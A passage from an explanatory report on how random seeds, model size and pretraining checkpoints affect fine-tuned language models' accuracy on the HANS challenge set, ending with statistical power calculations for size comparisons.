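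McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" The training questions fit two rules, so a network could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct, or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used sentences like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and moving the first auxiliary gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

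Researchers trained 1,200 networks, 100 for each of six designs in each of two versions of the language. Many designs varied considerably between runs. For example, most networks of one design moved the first auxiliary to form a question, but one network almost always moved the correct auxiliary. Another design moved the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time, whatever the seed.

Ambiguous data therefore don't always make runs differ. The seed matters when a model's design doesn't strongly favor one of the rules that fit the data. BERT may strongly favor the heuristic on passives, where MNLI contains little evidence against it and all 100 runs made the same mistake.

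Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, tested whether networks could apply two lookup tables in sequence, the second to the output of the first. Each table maps three-bit strings to three-bit strings. For each of 64 combinations of tables, they withheld two of the eight possible inputs. The main experiment had 50,000 networks, though McCoy and colleagues later gave the number as 5,000.

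Most of the networks mastered the inputs they had seen, but average accuracy on withheld inputs was 19.6%. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. A study with ten or twenty runs would probably have missed these high scorers. When Liška and colleagues trained other networks on combined tables without first teaching the tables separately, the share above 90% rose to 5.55%. Changing the training data thus made the general solution more likely but didn't guarantee it.

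### When runs commit to one rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, returned to the question task and trained transformers, the type of network that BERT uses, from scratch. They left the ambiguous questions unchanged but varied the statements that the network had to copy in a second task. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", while others had the clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

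All networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions. When the copied statements had clauses only at the end, the networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When the clauses came between the subject and verb, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule. So examples from another task can influence which rule a network learns, even if they don't directly show how to form the question.

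Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome less predictable. Qin and colleagues measured each run's accuracy on unambiguous questions every 2,000 training steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/T) Σ |accₜ − accₜ₋₁|

Here T is the number of checkpoints, and a high TV means that accuracy swung widely during training. Runs with stable accuracy always ended at either 0% or 100%, so they followed one rule throughout. With mixed data, runs with different seeds could settle on opposite rules. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy often ended between 0% and 100%.

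The variety of sentence structures in the copied statements mattered too. With fewer than five structures, networks were stable but had only memorised which rule to use for familiar structures. Runs were unstable with about five to 20 structures, and networks reliably learned the general rule with 50 or more.

The BERT scores look more like Qin and colleagues' unstable runs than their stable ones. The scores on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap are spread between 5% and 55% rather than clustered at 0% and 100%, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rises and falls throughout fine-tuning. This comparison is only suggestive, because Qin and colleagues used a 72-word vocabulary and no pretraining.

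### Two-peaked scores in a newer language model

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that scores across seeds formed two separate clusters on several tasks. In one task, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For many network sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between.

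They also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. Pretraining it many times would have taken too much compute, so they gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights and continued training. The training data were 90% news text and 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Of 80 runs, some scored near 0% on MMLU and others 25% or more.

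All-or-nothing scoring can create two peaks artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at the loss, which varies continuously. The loss still had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Scores depended heavily on the amount of relevant data. With 5% exam questions, most runs stayed near 0%, and with more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

The exam runs that scored near 0% had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, although the training data contained such questions. The exam result therefore doesn't show equally accurate models learning different rules. The addition result is more relevant to HANS because the test sums were longer than any in training.

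When scores have two peaks, the mean may not be close to any run's score. If half the runs score 10% and half score 90%, the mean is 50%, and the useful facts are the share of successful runs and their scores.

### Adding examples that settle the question

If ambiguity in MNLI causes the spread on HANS, adding examples that contradict the heuristic should bring runs closer together and raise their average accuracy. Min and colleagues partly tested this in 2020. Adding 1,215 subject-object swaps to MNLI raised mean accuracy on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap cases from 28% to 73%. As a control, they added MNLI pairs with shuffled words and random labels. This brought no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the swapped sentences, not just from seeing unusual ones.

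On subject-object swaps, the standard deviation fell from 17 points without the extra examples to at most 1.9 points with them. Mean accuracy over the 15 runs with the extra examples rounded to 100%, so it was at least 99.5%. The standard deviation would be largest if all the errors came from a single run, and that run would still have scored at least 92.5%.

It is unclear whether the spread between runs shrank on other subcases, because Min and colleagues tabulated only means and plotted the individual runs as dots. The means on the other heuristic-inconsistent subcases stayed below 90%, so runs could still differ substantially there. Accuracy also fell from 96% to 77% on the other lexical-overlap subcases where "entailment" is correct, which gives runs room to differ where they had almost none before. The extra examples settled how the models treat a simple swap, but apparently only partly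 settled how they treat other constructions.

A higher average can come with a larger spread between runs. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base with a method for weakening shortcuts, and its standard deviation on the HANS total was 4.08 points, compared with 1.65 without the method, with three seeds in each case. Chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in seven, but the result is still a reason not to assume that weakening shortcuts also makes runs more consistent.

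### Is the variation only noise from a finite test set?

Jordan instead attributes much of the variation between runs to luck with the examples in a particular test set, which would not carry over to new examples.

Jordan shows that some variation of this kind is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that if 30% of runs label certain sentence pairs as paraphrases, about 30% of those pairs really are paraphrases. For a task with two labels, an error rate e and n test examples, the expected variance between runs is then

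e / (2n) + (1 − 1/n) × variance of true accuracy

With a 20% error rate and 1,000 examples, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 / 2,000), or 1 percentage point, even if all runs are equally good.

The table compares Jordan's 1,000 runs of BERT-base on the paraphrase dataset MRPC with 1,000 runs of BERT-large. The standard deviations are in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from them.

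| Model | Test accuracy | Estimated true accuracy | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

For BERT-base, choosing a seed by validation accuracy barely improves test accuracy. The 15% of runs with the best validation accuracy were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, the differences between runs are mostly real.

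The argument does not extend to challenge sets, and Jordan lists an exception for test data that differ from the training data. HANS also violates the calibration assumption, because nearly all BERT runs answer "entailment" on passive pairs but only half of those pairs are entailments.

The covariance analysis also showed that nearly all the variation on HANS would reappear on new sentences from the same templates.

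Jordan's argument strengthens the case that the runs are equally good on ordinary test data, since their true MNLI accuracies are even closer than their measured accuracies.

### Runs that fail to train

Unstable fine-tuning, Jordan's other exception, causes BERT-large's wide spread on MRPC, where its test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Unlike a run that has learned a shortcut, a failed run also does badly on ordinary test data, so researchers can find and discard it without a challenge set.

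Failed runs also have different remedies. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues, who recommend raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer at a lower rate and restoring the optimiser's missing correction step. These changes help a run fit the training data, but they don't add information about which rule to learn. All 100 BERT runs scored at least 83.6% on MNLI, so none had failed, and these changes would probably not remove their spread on HANS.

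Including failed runs can exaggerate how much models differ in their use of shortcuts. If one run in ten fails and labels nearly everything "neutral", it will score close to 100% on the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS, because the scorer counts "neutral" as non-entailment. That run would raise both the mean and the spread without learning anything about syntax. Checking each run's MNLI accuracy first avoids this.

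### Initial weights or data order?

The 100 BERT runs changed the classifier's initial weights and the data order together, so they can't show which matters more. In Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs on RTE, each factor alone accounted for less than a tenth of the variance. Most of the variance came from how the two combine, or from other randomness such as dropout. But many RTE runs fail, so these shares may not apply to which rule a model learns.

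Liška and colleagues tested the effect of initial weights more directly. They retrained one of their most successful networks 1,000 times from its original initial weights, then did the same with one of the least successful. The two sets of scores had similar distributions, so the successful network's initial weights did not improve the odds of success. The outcome depended on the order of the tasks and weight updates.

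Initial weights seem to matter for BERT's two basins. Juneja and colleagues trained some BERT models in two stages, first only the classifier and then the whole network. The first stage has a single best solution, so all runs should start the second with nearly the same classifier. The two groups largely disappeared, though one run was still a slight outlier. The distribution of lexical-overlap scores shifted only slightly, which is further evidence that the basins explain just part of the spread.

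Studies of other networks disagree about whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. In Jordan's review, one group found that fixing the initial weights made runs more alike while fixing the data order had no effect, and another found that data order had the larger influence. Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights and got as much variation as from a new seed. Jordan reproduced this result, though it depended on the length of training. If training is this sensitive, almost any small change can lead to a different solution. Fixing the seed then makes one outcome repeatable, but that outcome may not be typical.

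## What repeated runs show about larger and smaller models

Averaged over several runs, larger models usually do better than smaller ones on shortcut tests, but the gain depends heavily on the model family, the test and the length of fine-tuning. The gain from base to large versions ranges from about 10 points for BERT on HANS to zero for RoBERTa on the word-overlap set. Larger models' scores don't consistently vary less from run to run, and on the negation set they vary much more.

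### Base and large versions over ten runs

The table shows mean accuracy in percent over Zhou and colleagues' ten runs of each model, with between-run standard deviations in brackets.

| Test set | Family | Base | Large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, all categories | BERT | 62.31 (1.51) | 72.42 (1.78) | 10.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 72.45 (1.02) | 75.90 (0.99) | 3.5 |
| | XLNet | 66.29 (1.08) | 75.75 (1.22) | 9.5 |
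| Negation | BERT | 55.37 (0.65) | 62.25 (1.55) | 6.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 57.39 (0.63) | 60.03 (2.04) | 2.6 |
| | XLNet | 57.18 (0.56) | 60.46 (3.25) | 3.3 |
| Word overlap | BERT | 59.57 (0.90) | 64.48 (1.71) | 4.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 63.38 (0.98) | 63.10 (1.71) | −0.3 |
| | XLNet | 63.70 (2.04) | 67.47 (2.37) | 3.8 |

The large versions gained only 1.9 to 2.7 points on ordinary MNLI data. If nearly all the improvement on HANS comes from its heuristic-inconsistent half, a 10-point gain in the overall score means a gain of about 20 points on that half.

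With ten runs per model, the standard error of a gain is

√((s_base² + s_large²) / 10)

where s is the between-run standard deviation. For XLNet on negation, this is 1.04 points, so the gain of 3.3 is about three standard errors. The other gains are even clearer, apart from RoBERTa's result on word overlap, which is consistent with no difference. Luck with the fine-tuning seed is therefore an unlikely explanation for eight of the nine results.

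Comparing single runs would have been much less reliable. If scores follow a bell curve, one run of XLNet-large would score below one run of XLNet-base on the negation set about one time in six. For RoBERTa, the large model would score below the base model about one time in nine.

Larger models varied more between runs on some tests but not on others. On negation, the larger model in all three families had a wider spread, so it needs more runs to estimate its mean as precisely. The increase was smallest for BERT, from 0.65 to 1.55 points. If the true spreads were equal, ten runs of each model would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. The spread on word overlap also grew in every family, but less clearly. On HANS it hardly changed, and on MNLI it fell for BERT and XLNet and rose slightly for RoBERTa.

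### Six sizes of BERT on HANS

Comparing only two sizes can't show the size at which an improvement begins. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI, along with two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. They ran each model three times with a standard training program from a widely used software library, and three to 16 times with a program they wrote themselves. The table gives accuracy on all of HANS, with standard deviations in brackets.

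| Model | Weights (millions) | Standard program, 3 runs | Own program | Runs with own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (0.02) | 5 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 51.0 (0.04) | 52.3 (0.3) | 10 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 50.4 (0.1) | 51.1 (0.3) | 5 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 51.0 (0.3) | 52.0 (0.4) | 5 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0 (0.8) | 69 (4) | 16 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0 (2.0) | 77.8 (2.4) | 3 |
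| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1 (1.1) | 77.7 (1.7) | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0 (0.6) | 82.1 (1.0) | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6 (0.8) | 69.2 (2.2) | 4 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 70.6 (2.9) | 70.5 (1.6) | 4 |

The four smallest BERT models, from tiny to medium, all scored close to 50% on HANS, even though medium is nearly ten times larger than tiny and MNLI accuracy rose from 64% to 80% with the standard program. HANS scores improved only at the base or large size.

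The smallest models' scores vary little between runs, mostly because of a floor effect. With the researchers' own program, the spread was largest for BERT-base, the smallest model to score well above chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that results vary most when a model is on the boundary between failing and succeeding, though three runs of BERT-large are too few to show that its spread is really smaller.

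The program mattered more than the seed. BERT-base scored 54% with one program and 69% with the other, though its MNLI accuracy differed by only about 0.3 points. The gain from BERT-base to BERT-large was therefore 18 points with the standard program but 9 with the other. Bhargava and colleagues used the same optimiser and similar learning rates in both, and they suggest that different batch sizes may explain why their program gave more variable results. Repeating runs within one program can't show this kind of difference.

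The number of weights also predicts scores poorly across model families. Both ALBERT models have fewer weights than BERT-small, yet they scored between 67% and 71%. ALBERT-large scored 4 points higher than ALBERT-base with one program and 1 point higher with the other, which is weak evidence that size helps in that family.

### Longer fine-tuning changes the gap

Larger models may simply stop relying on a shortcut earlier in fine-tuning than smaller ones. To study this, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested models after one and six passes over MNLI. They fine-tuned each model six times, with three seeds at each of two learning rates, and reported medians without a measure of spread.

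The next table covers only the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Its last column is the average of the two columns before it.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | Average on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 1 | 71.8 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 49 |
| | 6 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50 |
| | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 53 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59 |
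| | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 55 |
| | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 91 |
| | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96 |

After one pass, RoBERTa-large scored 72 points higher than RoBERTa-base on the heuristic-inconsistent examples. After six passes, the gap was 16 points, so most of the early gap came from RoBERTa-large learning faster. The gap between the large and base BERT models was 24 points at both stages.

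Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting accuracy where it is wrong from accuracy where it is right. By this measure, BERT-mini's reliance fell from 91 points to 28, but its average accuracy stayed at about 50%. After six passes, it answered "entailment" on 64% of the examples where that was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, so it gave the answer less often but was no better at telling the two kinds of example apart. BERT-base shows nearly the same pattern. BERT-large and both RoBERTa models did learn to tell them apart.

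The researchers suspect that the advantage of larger models exists before fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by the probability that three versions of GPT-2 assigned them, then tested how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words in the top and bottom fifths. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. The large versions' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower than the base versions' on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones.

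A model that handles rare text better may also learn more from the few MNLI examples that contradict the heuristic. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test whether such a model learns more from those examples. Bhargava and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Tu and colleagues, who found that longer fine-tuning no longer helped once they removed the HANS-like examples from the training data.

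### OPT models with up to 30 billion weights

The best evidence from repeated runs of much larger models comes from Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same data. OPT is a decoder model, pretrained to predict the next word.

Their setup differs from full MNLI training. Each run used only 16 training examples, and each of the ten seeds drew a different set, so the seed changed the content of the training data as well as its order. The researchers left out neutral pairs and had the model answer "Yes" or "No" instead of using a new classifier. They trained every model size for 40 passes at the same learning rate and tested it on both halves of HANS's lexical-overlap category.

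The table shows how many percentage points each size gained on HANS over the 125-million model, which scored about 50%. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and chose one per run, either by its accuracy on ordinary data or by its accuracy on HANS itself. (The caption for the second set of results also names ordinary data, but the accompanying text and the higher scores indicate that the choice was based on HANS.)

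| Size | MNLI, chosen on ordinary data | MNLI, chosen on HANS | RTE, chosen on ordinary data | RTE, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 6.7 billion | 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 17 | 9 | 15 |

The three largest models did better than the rest in every column, but the largest was not always the best. With MNLI training, the ranking of the 13-billion and 30-billion-parameter models depended on how the researchers chose checkpoints. The 30-billion model averaged 4 points lower than the 13-billion model when they chose checkpoints on ordinary data, and 3 points higher when they chose them on HANS.

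Mosbach and colleagues plot all ten runs for each size and describe the variation as large, but they don't tabulate standard deviations. They test whether fine-tuning differs significantly from prompting, but not whether fine-tuned models of different sizes differ from each other, so the 4-point difference could be noise. In some runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, HANS accuracy also changed sharply after about 75 training steps, so the swings that Zhou and colleagues saw in BERT still occur in a model a hundred times larger.

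Like BERT, OPT seems to have a size threshold, which falls between 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights in three of the four columns. BERT-large passed its threshold with 340 million weights, but it was trained on all of MNLI. The size at which models start to do well therefore depends on the training setup. With more training examples, the larger OPT models scored higher on HANS, but the smallest still scored poorly.

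Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same data in the same order. When they chose checkpoints by performance on ordinary data, the versions with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights scored 4, 3, 7 and 9 points higher on HANS than the 410-million version. Larger models therefore tended to score higher in this second family too, but the spread across runs is again not tabulated.

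### Examples on which the larger model does worse

A larger model can score higher on average and still do worse on particular examples. Zhong and colleagues looked for such examples using 50 runs of each BERT size, five from each of ten checkpoints. The sizes ranged from mini, with four layers, to large, with 24.

Comparing one run of each model size would be misleading. In such a comparison, BERT-large was wrong on 4.5% of MNLI examples that BERT-base got right. But two BERT-base runs with different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on about 8% of examples, so most of that 4.5% could be due to chance.

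The researchers therefore calculated, for each example, the share of runs that got it right at each size, and subtracted the small model's share from the large model's to get a difference, d. They counted the examples with d at or below a negative threshold t, then estimated how many would fall there by chance. To do this, they split the checkpoints into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large models, and calculated the difference d′ between the groups' shares. Since the groups have the same make-up, any difference between them is due to chance.

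If the seeds are independent, the true share of examples on which the larger model is worse is at least the expected value of

share(d ≤ t) − share(d′ ≤ t)

Subtracting the mixed-group figure works because, on average, it removes at least as many false losses as the real comparison contains. When the larger model is really at least as good on an example, an apparent loss of a given size is at least as likely between mixed groups as between the actual model sizes.

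Fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint aren't independent, so the researchers combined each set of five into a single prediction. With t = −0.4, BERT-large appeared to do worse than BERT-mini on 4.22% of MNLI examples, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. BERT-large is therefore worse than BERT-mini on at least 3.9% of examples, although its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. It is also worse than BERT-base on at least 1.2% of examples, with overall accuracy about 2.5 points higher.

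Wrong labels explain some of these losses. One researcher examined examples that BERT-mini nearly always got right and BERT-large nearly always got wrong, mixed with ordinary examples, without knowing which were which. The official label was clearly correct for 66% of the examples BERT-large got wrong and 86% of the ordinary ones. Many losses therefore occur on correctly labelled examples, but the researchers found no pattern in them. These losses are not evidence that larger models use more shortcuts.

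These runs also show how noise in single answers changes with size:

| Size | Answers changed by a new fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning variance | Pretraining variance | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 0.036 | 0.017 | 32% |
| Small | 7.2% | 0.036 | 0.017 | 32% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 0.040 | 0.014 | 26% |
| Base | 8.5% | 0.043 | 0.010 | 19% |
| Large | 8.6% | 0.043 | 0.007 | 14% |

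Larger models were more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed and less sensitive to the pretraining seed. The fine-tuning result held across three tasks and two ways of measuring error. Sensitivity to the pretraining seed generally fell only from the base model to the large one. The extra variation in individual answers hardly affected accuracy on ordinary data, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points at every model size.

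It could matter more on a challenge set. Zhong and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on HANS and the stress tests, and released the models and predictions. Researchers could use these data to compare model sizes on shortcut tests, with ten pretrained copies of each size.

### What else changes with size

The studies differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Runs per size | Pretrained copies per size | Learning rate | Main test |
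|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Same for all | HANS and stress tests |
| Bhargava and colleagues | 3 to 16 | 1 | Similar in both programs | HANS |
| Bandel and colleagues | 6 | 1 | Two per model | HANS, lexical overlap |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Same for all | HANS, lexical overlap |
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 | 10 | Tuned for each size | Ordinary MNLI data |

Pretraining can matter as much as size. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the HANS accuracies of RoBERTa-base and BERT-large were within 0.1 points of each other. RoBERTa-base is about the size of BERT-base, but its developers used ten times more pretraining data and tuned the training settings. These changes raised HANS accuracy by 10 points, about as much as tripling BERT's size did. Comparing a small BERT with a large RoBERTa would therefore mix the effects of pretraining and size.

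A single learning rate may suit some model sizes better than others, though Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary tests that tuning such settings made little difference. Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size and kept the one with the best ordinary accuracy. This makes the comparison fairer on MNLI but not necessarily on HANS, because ordinary accuracy predicts HANS accuracy poorly.

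Most studies use only one pretrained checkpoint per model size, so a gain could come from the checkpoint rather than the size, and this is the hardest problem to fix.

D'Amour and colleagues' results from five BERT-large checkpoints suggest that the pretraining seed adds nearly as much variation on the negation set as the fine-tuning seed. If the same is true of the other large models, a new checkpoint would typically shift the mean by about 2 points for RoBERTa-large and 3 for XLNet-large. These models gained only 2.6 and 3.3 points over their base versions, so both gains could be due to chance differences between checkpoints. BERT's gain of 6.9 points is much less likely to be due to chance, because a new checkpoint would typically shift BERT-large's mean by only about 1.5 points.

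Across the 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints, accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS varied by nearly 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points for that half, or 2.5 for the HANS total. Two checkpoints of the same size would typically differ by about 3.5 points, as much as RoBERTa gained from base to large. BERT and XLNet gained about 10 points, nearly three times that difference, so size probably helped them. The 3.5-point estimate is probably somewhat high, because each MultiBERTs checkpoint had only five fine-tuning runs. It also assumes that other families vary as much as BERT-base.

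### Seed spread in newer models

Newer and larger models can still score poorly on HANS while scoring very well on MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports 91.7% on matched MNLI for Llama 3.1 8B and 92.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, with a method it labels "Prompt". On the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS, the two models scored 42.3% and 43.4%.

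The newer models' HANS totals were 70.6% and 71.5%. RoBERTa-large, with about a twentieth as many weights, averaged between 76% and 82% in the older studies. The training methods differ too much to conclude that the newer models are worse, but size alone clearly doesn't remove the shortcut. The results table gives one figure per model and no spread, so it can't show how much a new seed would change these scores.

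*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* has the same limitation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models on different amounts of MNLI data, then trained them further on real or synthetic examples. The HANS score of the model that had seen the full dataset fell noticeably but not steadily with further training, a result the researchers call inconclusive. Several seeds for each setting would have helped to show whether the fall was real.

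Recent studies that repeat runs mostly use older models or other tests. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base with their method for weakening shortcuts and found a mean score of 54.3% on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three seeds. That spread is larger than in the 100 BERT runs, but three seeds give only a rough estimate. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) repeated runs of RoBERTa-large but did not test them on challenge sets, and they name larger models as a priority for future work.

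Average accuracy still clearly varied between seeds in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning experiment, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs. The model from the weakest run also failed to answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so it had trouble following instructions as well as with logic. These results are evidence that the seed affects accuracy, but not that it affects shortcut use.

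Their experiment also can't show how the spread depends on size, because they deliberately chose models that need about the same amount of computation to run. All are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, here 3.6 to 4.0 billion. Anyone who compares such models by size has to decide whether to count all the weights or only those in use, a question that didn't arise with BERT.

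None of these recent studies combines repeated seeds, a shortcut test and several sizes of the same model. The OPT and Pythia experiments from 2023 come closest, but they used very few training examples, and their results include no table of the spread across seeds.

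## How many runs a size comparison needs

A size comparison needs more runs when the gap between the two model sizes is small relative to the variation between runs. On heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap, BERT-base has a between-run standard deviation of 12 points, so a study needs about 23 runs of each size to detect a 10-point gap reliably. A few runs are often enough for larger gaps or for tests where scores vary less between runs. But if all runs of one size start from the same pretrained checkpoint, more fine-tuning runs can only show that one checkpoint does better than another, not that size caused the difference.

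### Standard error, confidence interval and power

The mean of a few runs depends partly on luck. Its standard error estimates how far it typically is from the mean that infinitely many runs would give. With n runs and a between-run standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n. The five invented HANS scores in the first example had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of their mean is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points.

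A 95% confidence interval is a range around the mean, built so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. With many runs, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With few runs, s is uncertain too, so the multiplier rises to 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. The five runs above give an interval of 30 ± 12.4.

For the gap between two sizes, with n runs of each, the standard error is

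√((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

A gap is significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. If the two model sizes were equally good, 5% of experiments would produce a significant gap. Power is the probability of finding a significant gap when the true gap has a given magnitude. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

An interval reflects only the sources of chance included in its calculation. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion weights on BLEU and chrF++, two measures of how closely output matches a reference text. When the intervals reflected only the choice of test items, the larger model's small gains were clear on both measures. When they reflected the training seed, the gain remained clear on BLEU but not on chrF++.

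### Runs needed for a given gap

Suppose both sizes have the same between-run standard deviation σ. The standard error of the gap is then σ√(2/n), and an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

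n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Aiming for 90% power instead of 80% changes the power term in the formula from 0.84 to 1.28 and requires about a third more runs.

The same assumptions give the chance that the worse size comes out ahead. If scores follow a bell curve, a comparison of two single runs ranks the sizes wrongly with probability

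Φ(−δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table uses the σ of 12 points that McCoy and colleagues measured over 100 BERT-base runs and assumes that the other size varies equally.

| True gap (points) | Runs per size for 80% power | Wrong ranking, one run each | Wrong ranking, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 6 | 12% | 0.4% |
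| 10 | 23 | 28% | 9% |
| 5 | 91 | 38% | 26% |

The formula treats σ as known. In practice, a study has to estimate σ from the same runs, so it needs one or two more runs than the formula gives. A 30-point gap takes 4 runs instead of 3, and a 20-point gap takes 7 instead of 6.

With a standard deviation of 12 points, five runs per size, a common choice, would detect a true 10-point gap only about one time in five. The observed gap would have to exceed 17.5 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap by at least 75%. If only significant results are published, the literature will overstate how much size helps.

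*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts a difference between two single runs only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation expected for such a difference. On heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap, this threshold would be 2 × 12√2, or about 34 points.

### When the two sizes vary by different amounts

Larger models often vary more between runs, especially on the negation set. With standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes

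n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

The next table applies it to Zhou and colleagues' base and large models, assuming each observed gap is the true gap.

| Family and test | Standard deviation, base | Standard deviation, large | Gap | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS total | 1.51 | 1.78 | 10.1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa, HANS total | 1.02 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 2 |
| RoBERTa, negation | 0.63 | 2.04 | 2.6 | 6 |
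| XLNet, negation | 0.56 | 3.25 | 3.3 | 8 |
| RoBERTa, word overlap | 0.98 | 1.71 | −0.3 | about 390 |

A calculated requirement of one or two runs means only that the gap is large compared with the noise. A study still needs at least two runs of each size, and preferably three or more, to estimate that noise.

When results vary more across seeds for one model size, that size should get more of the runs. The most efficient split is proportional to the standard deviations, which for RoBERTa on negation means about three runs of the large model for each run of the base model. This needs eight runs in total instead of eleven or twelve. The saving in compute is smaller because each run of the large model uses more compute.

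Far fewer than 390 runs of each size can show something useful about RoBERTa and word overlap. Zhou and colleagues' ten runs give a 95% interval for the gap of about −1.6 to 1.1 points. This rules out a gain of 2 points for these two checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether the true difference is slightly positive or slightly negative. It makes more sense to base the number of runs on the smallest gap that would matter than on the gap an earlier study found.

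### More fine-tuning runs can't replace more checkpoints

These calculations treat the pretrained checkpoints as fixed. To support a claim about size in general, a study must also allow for the pretraining seed. With P checkpoints per size and R fine-tuning runs from each, the squared standard error of one size's mean is

σ²(pretraining) / P + σ²(fine-tuning) / (P × R)

The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the values for the two sizes. More fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term in each value. With one checkpoint per size, P is 1 and the first term stays the same however many runs there are.

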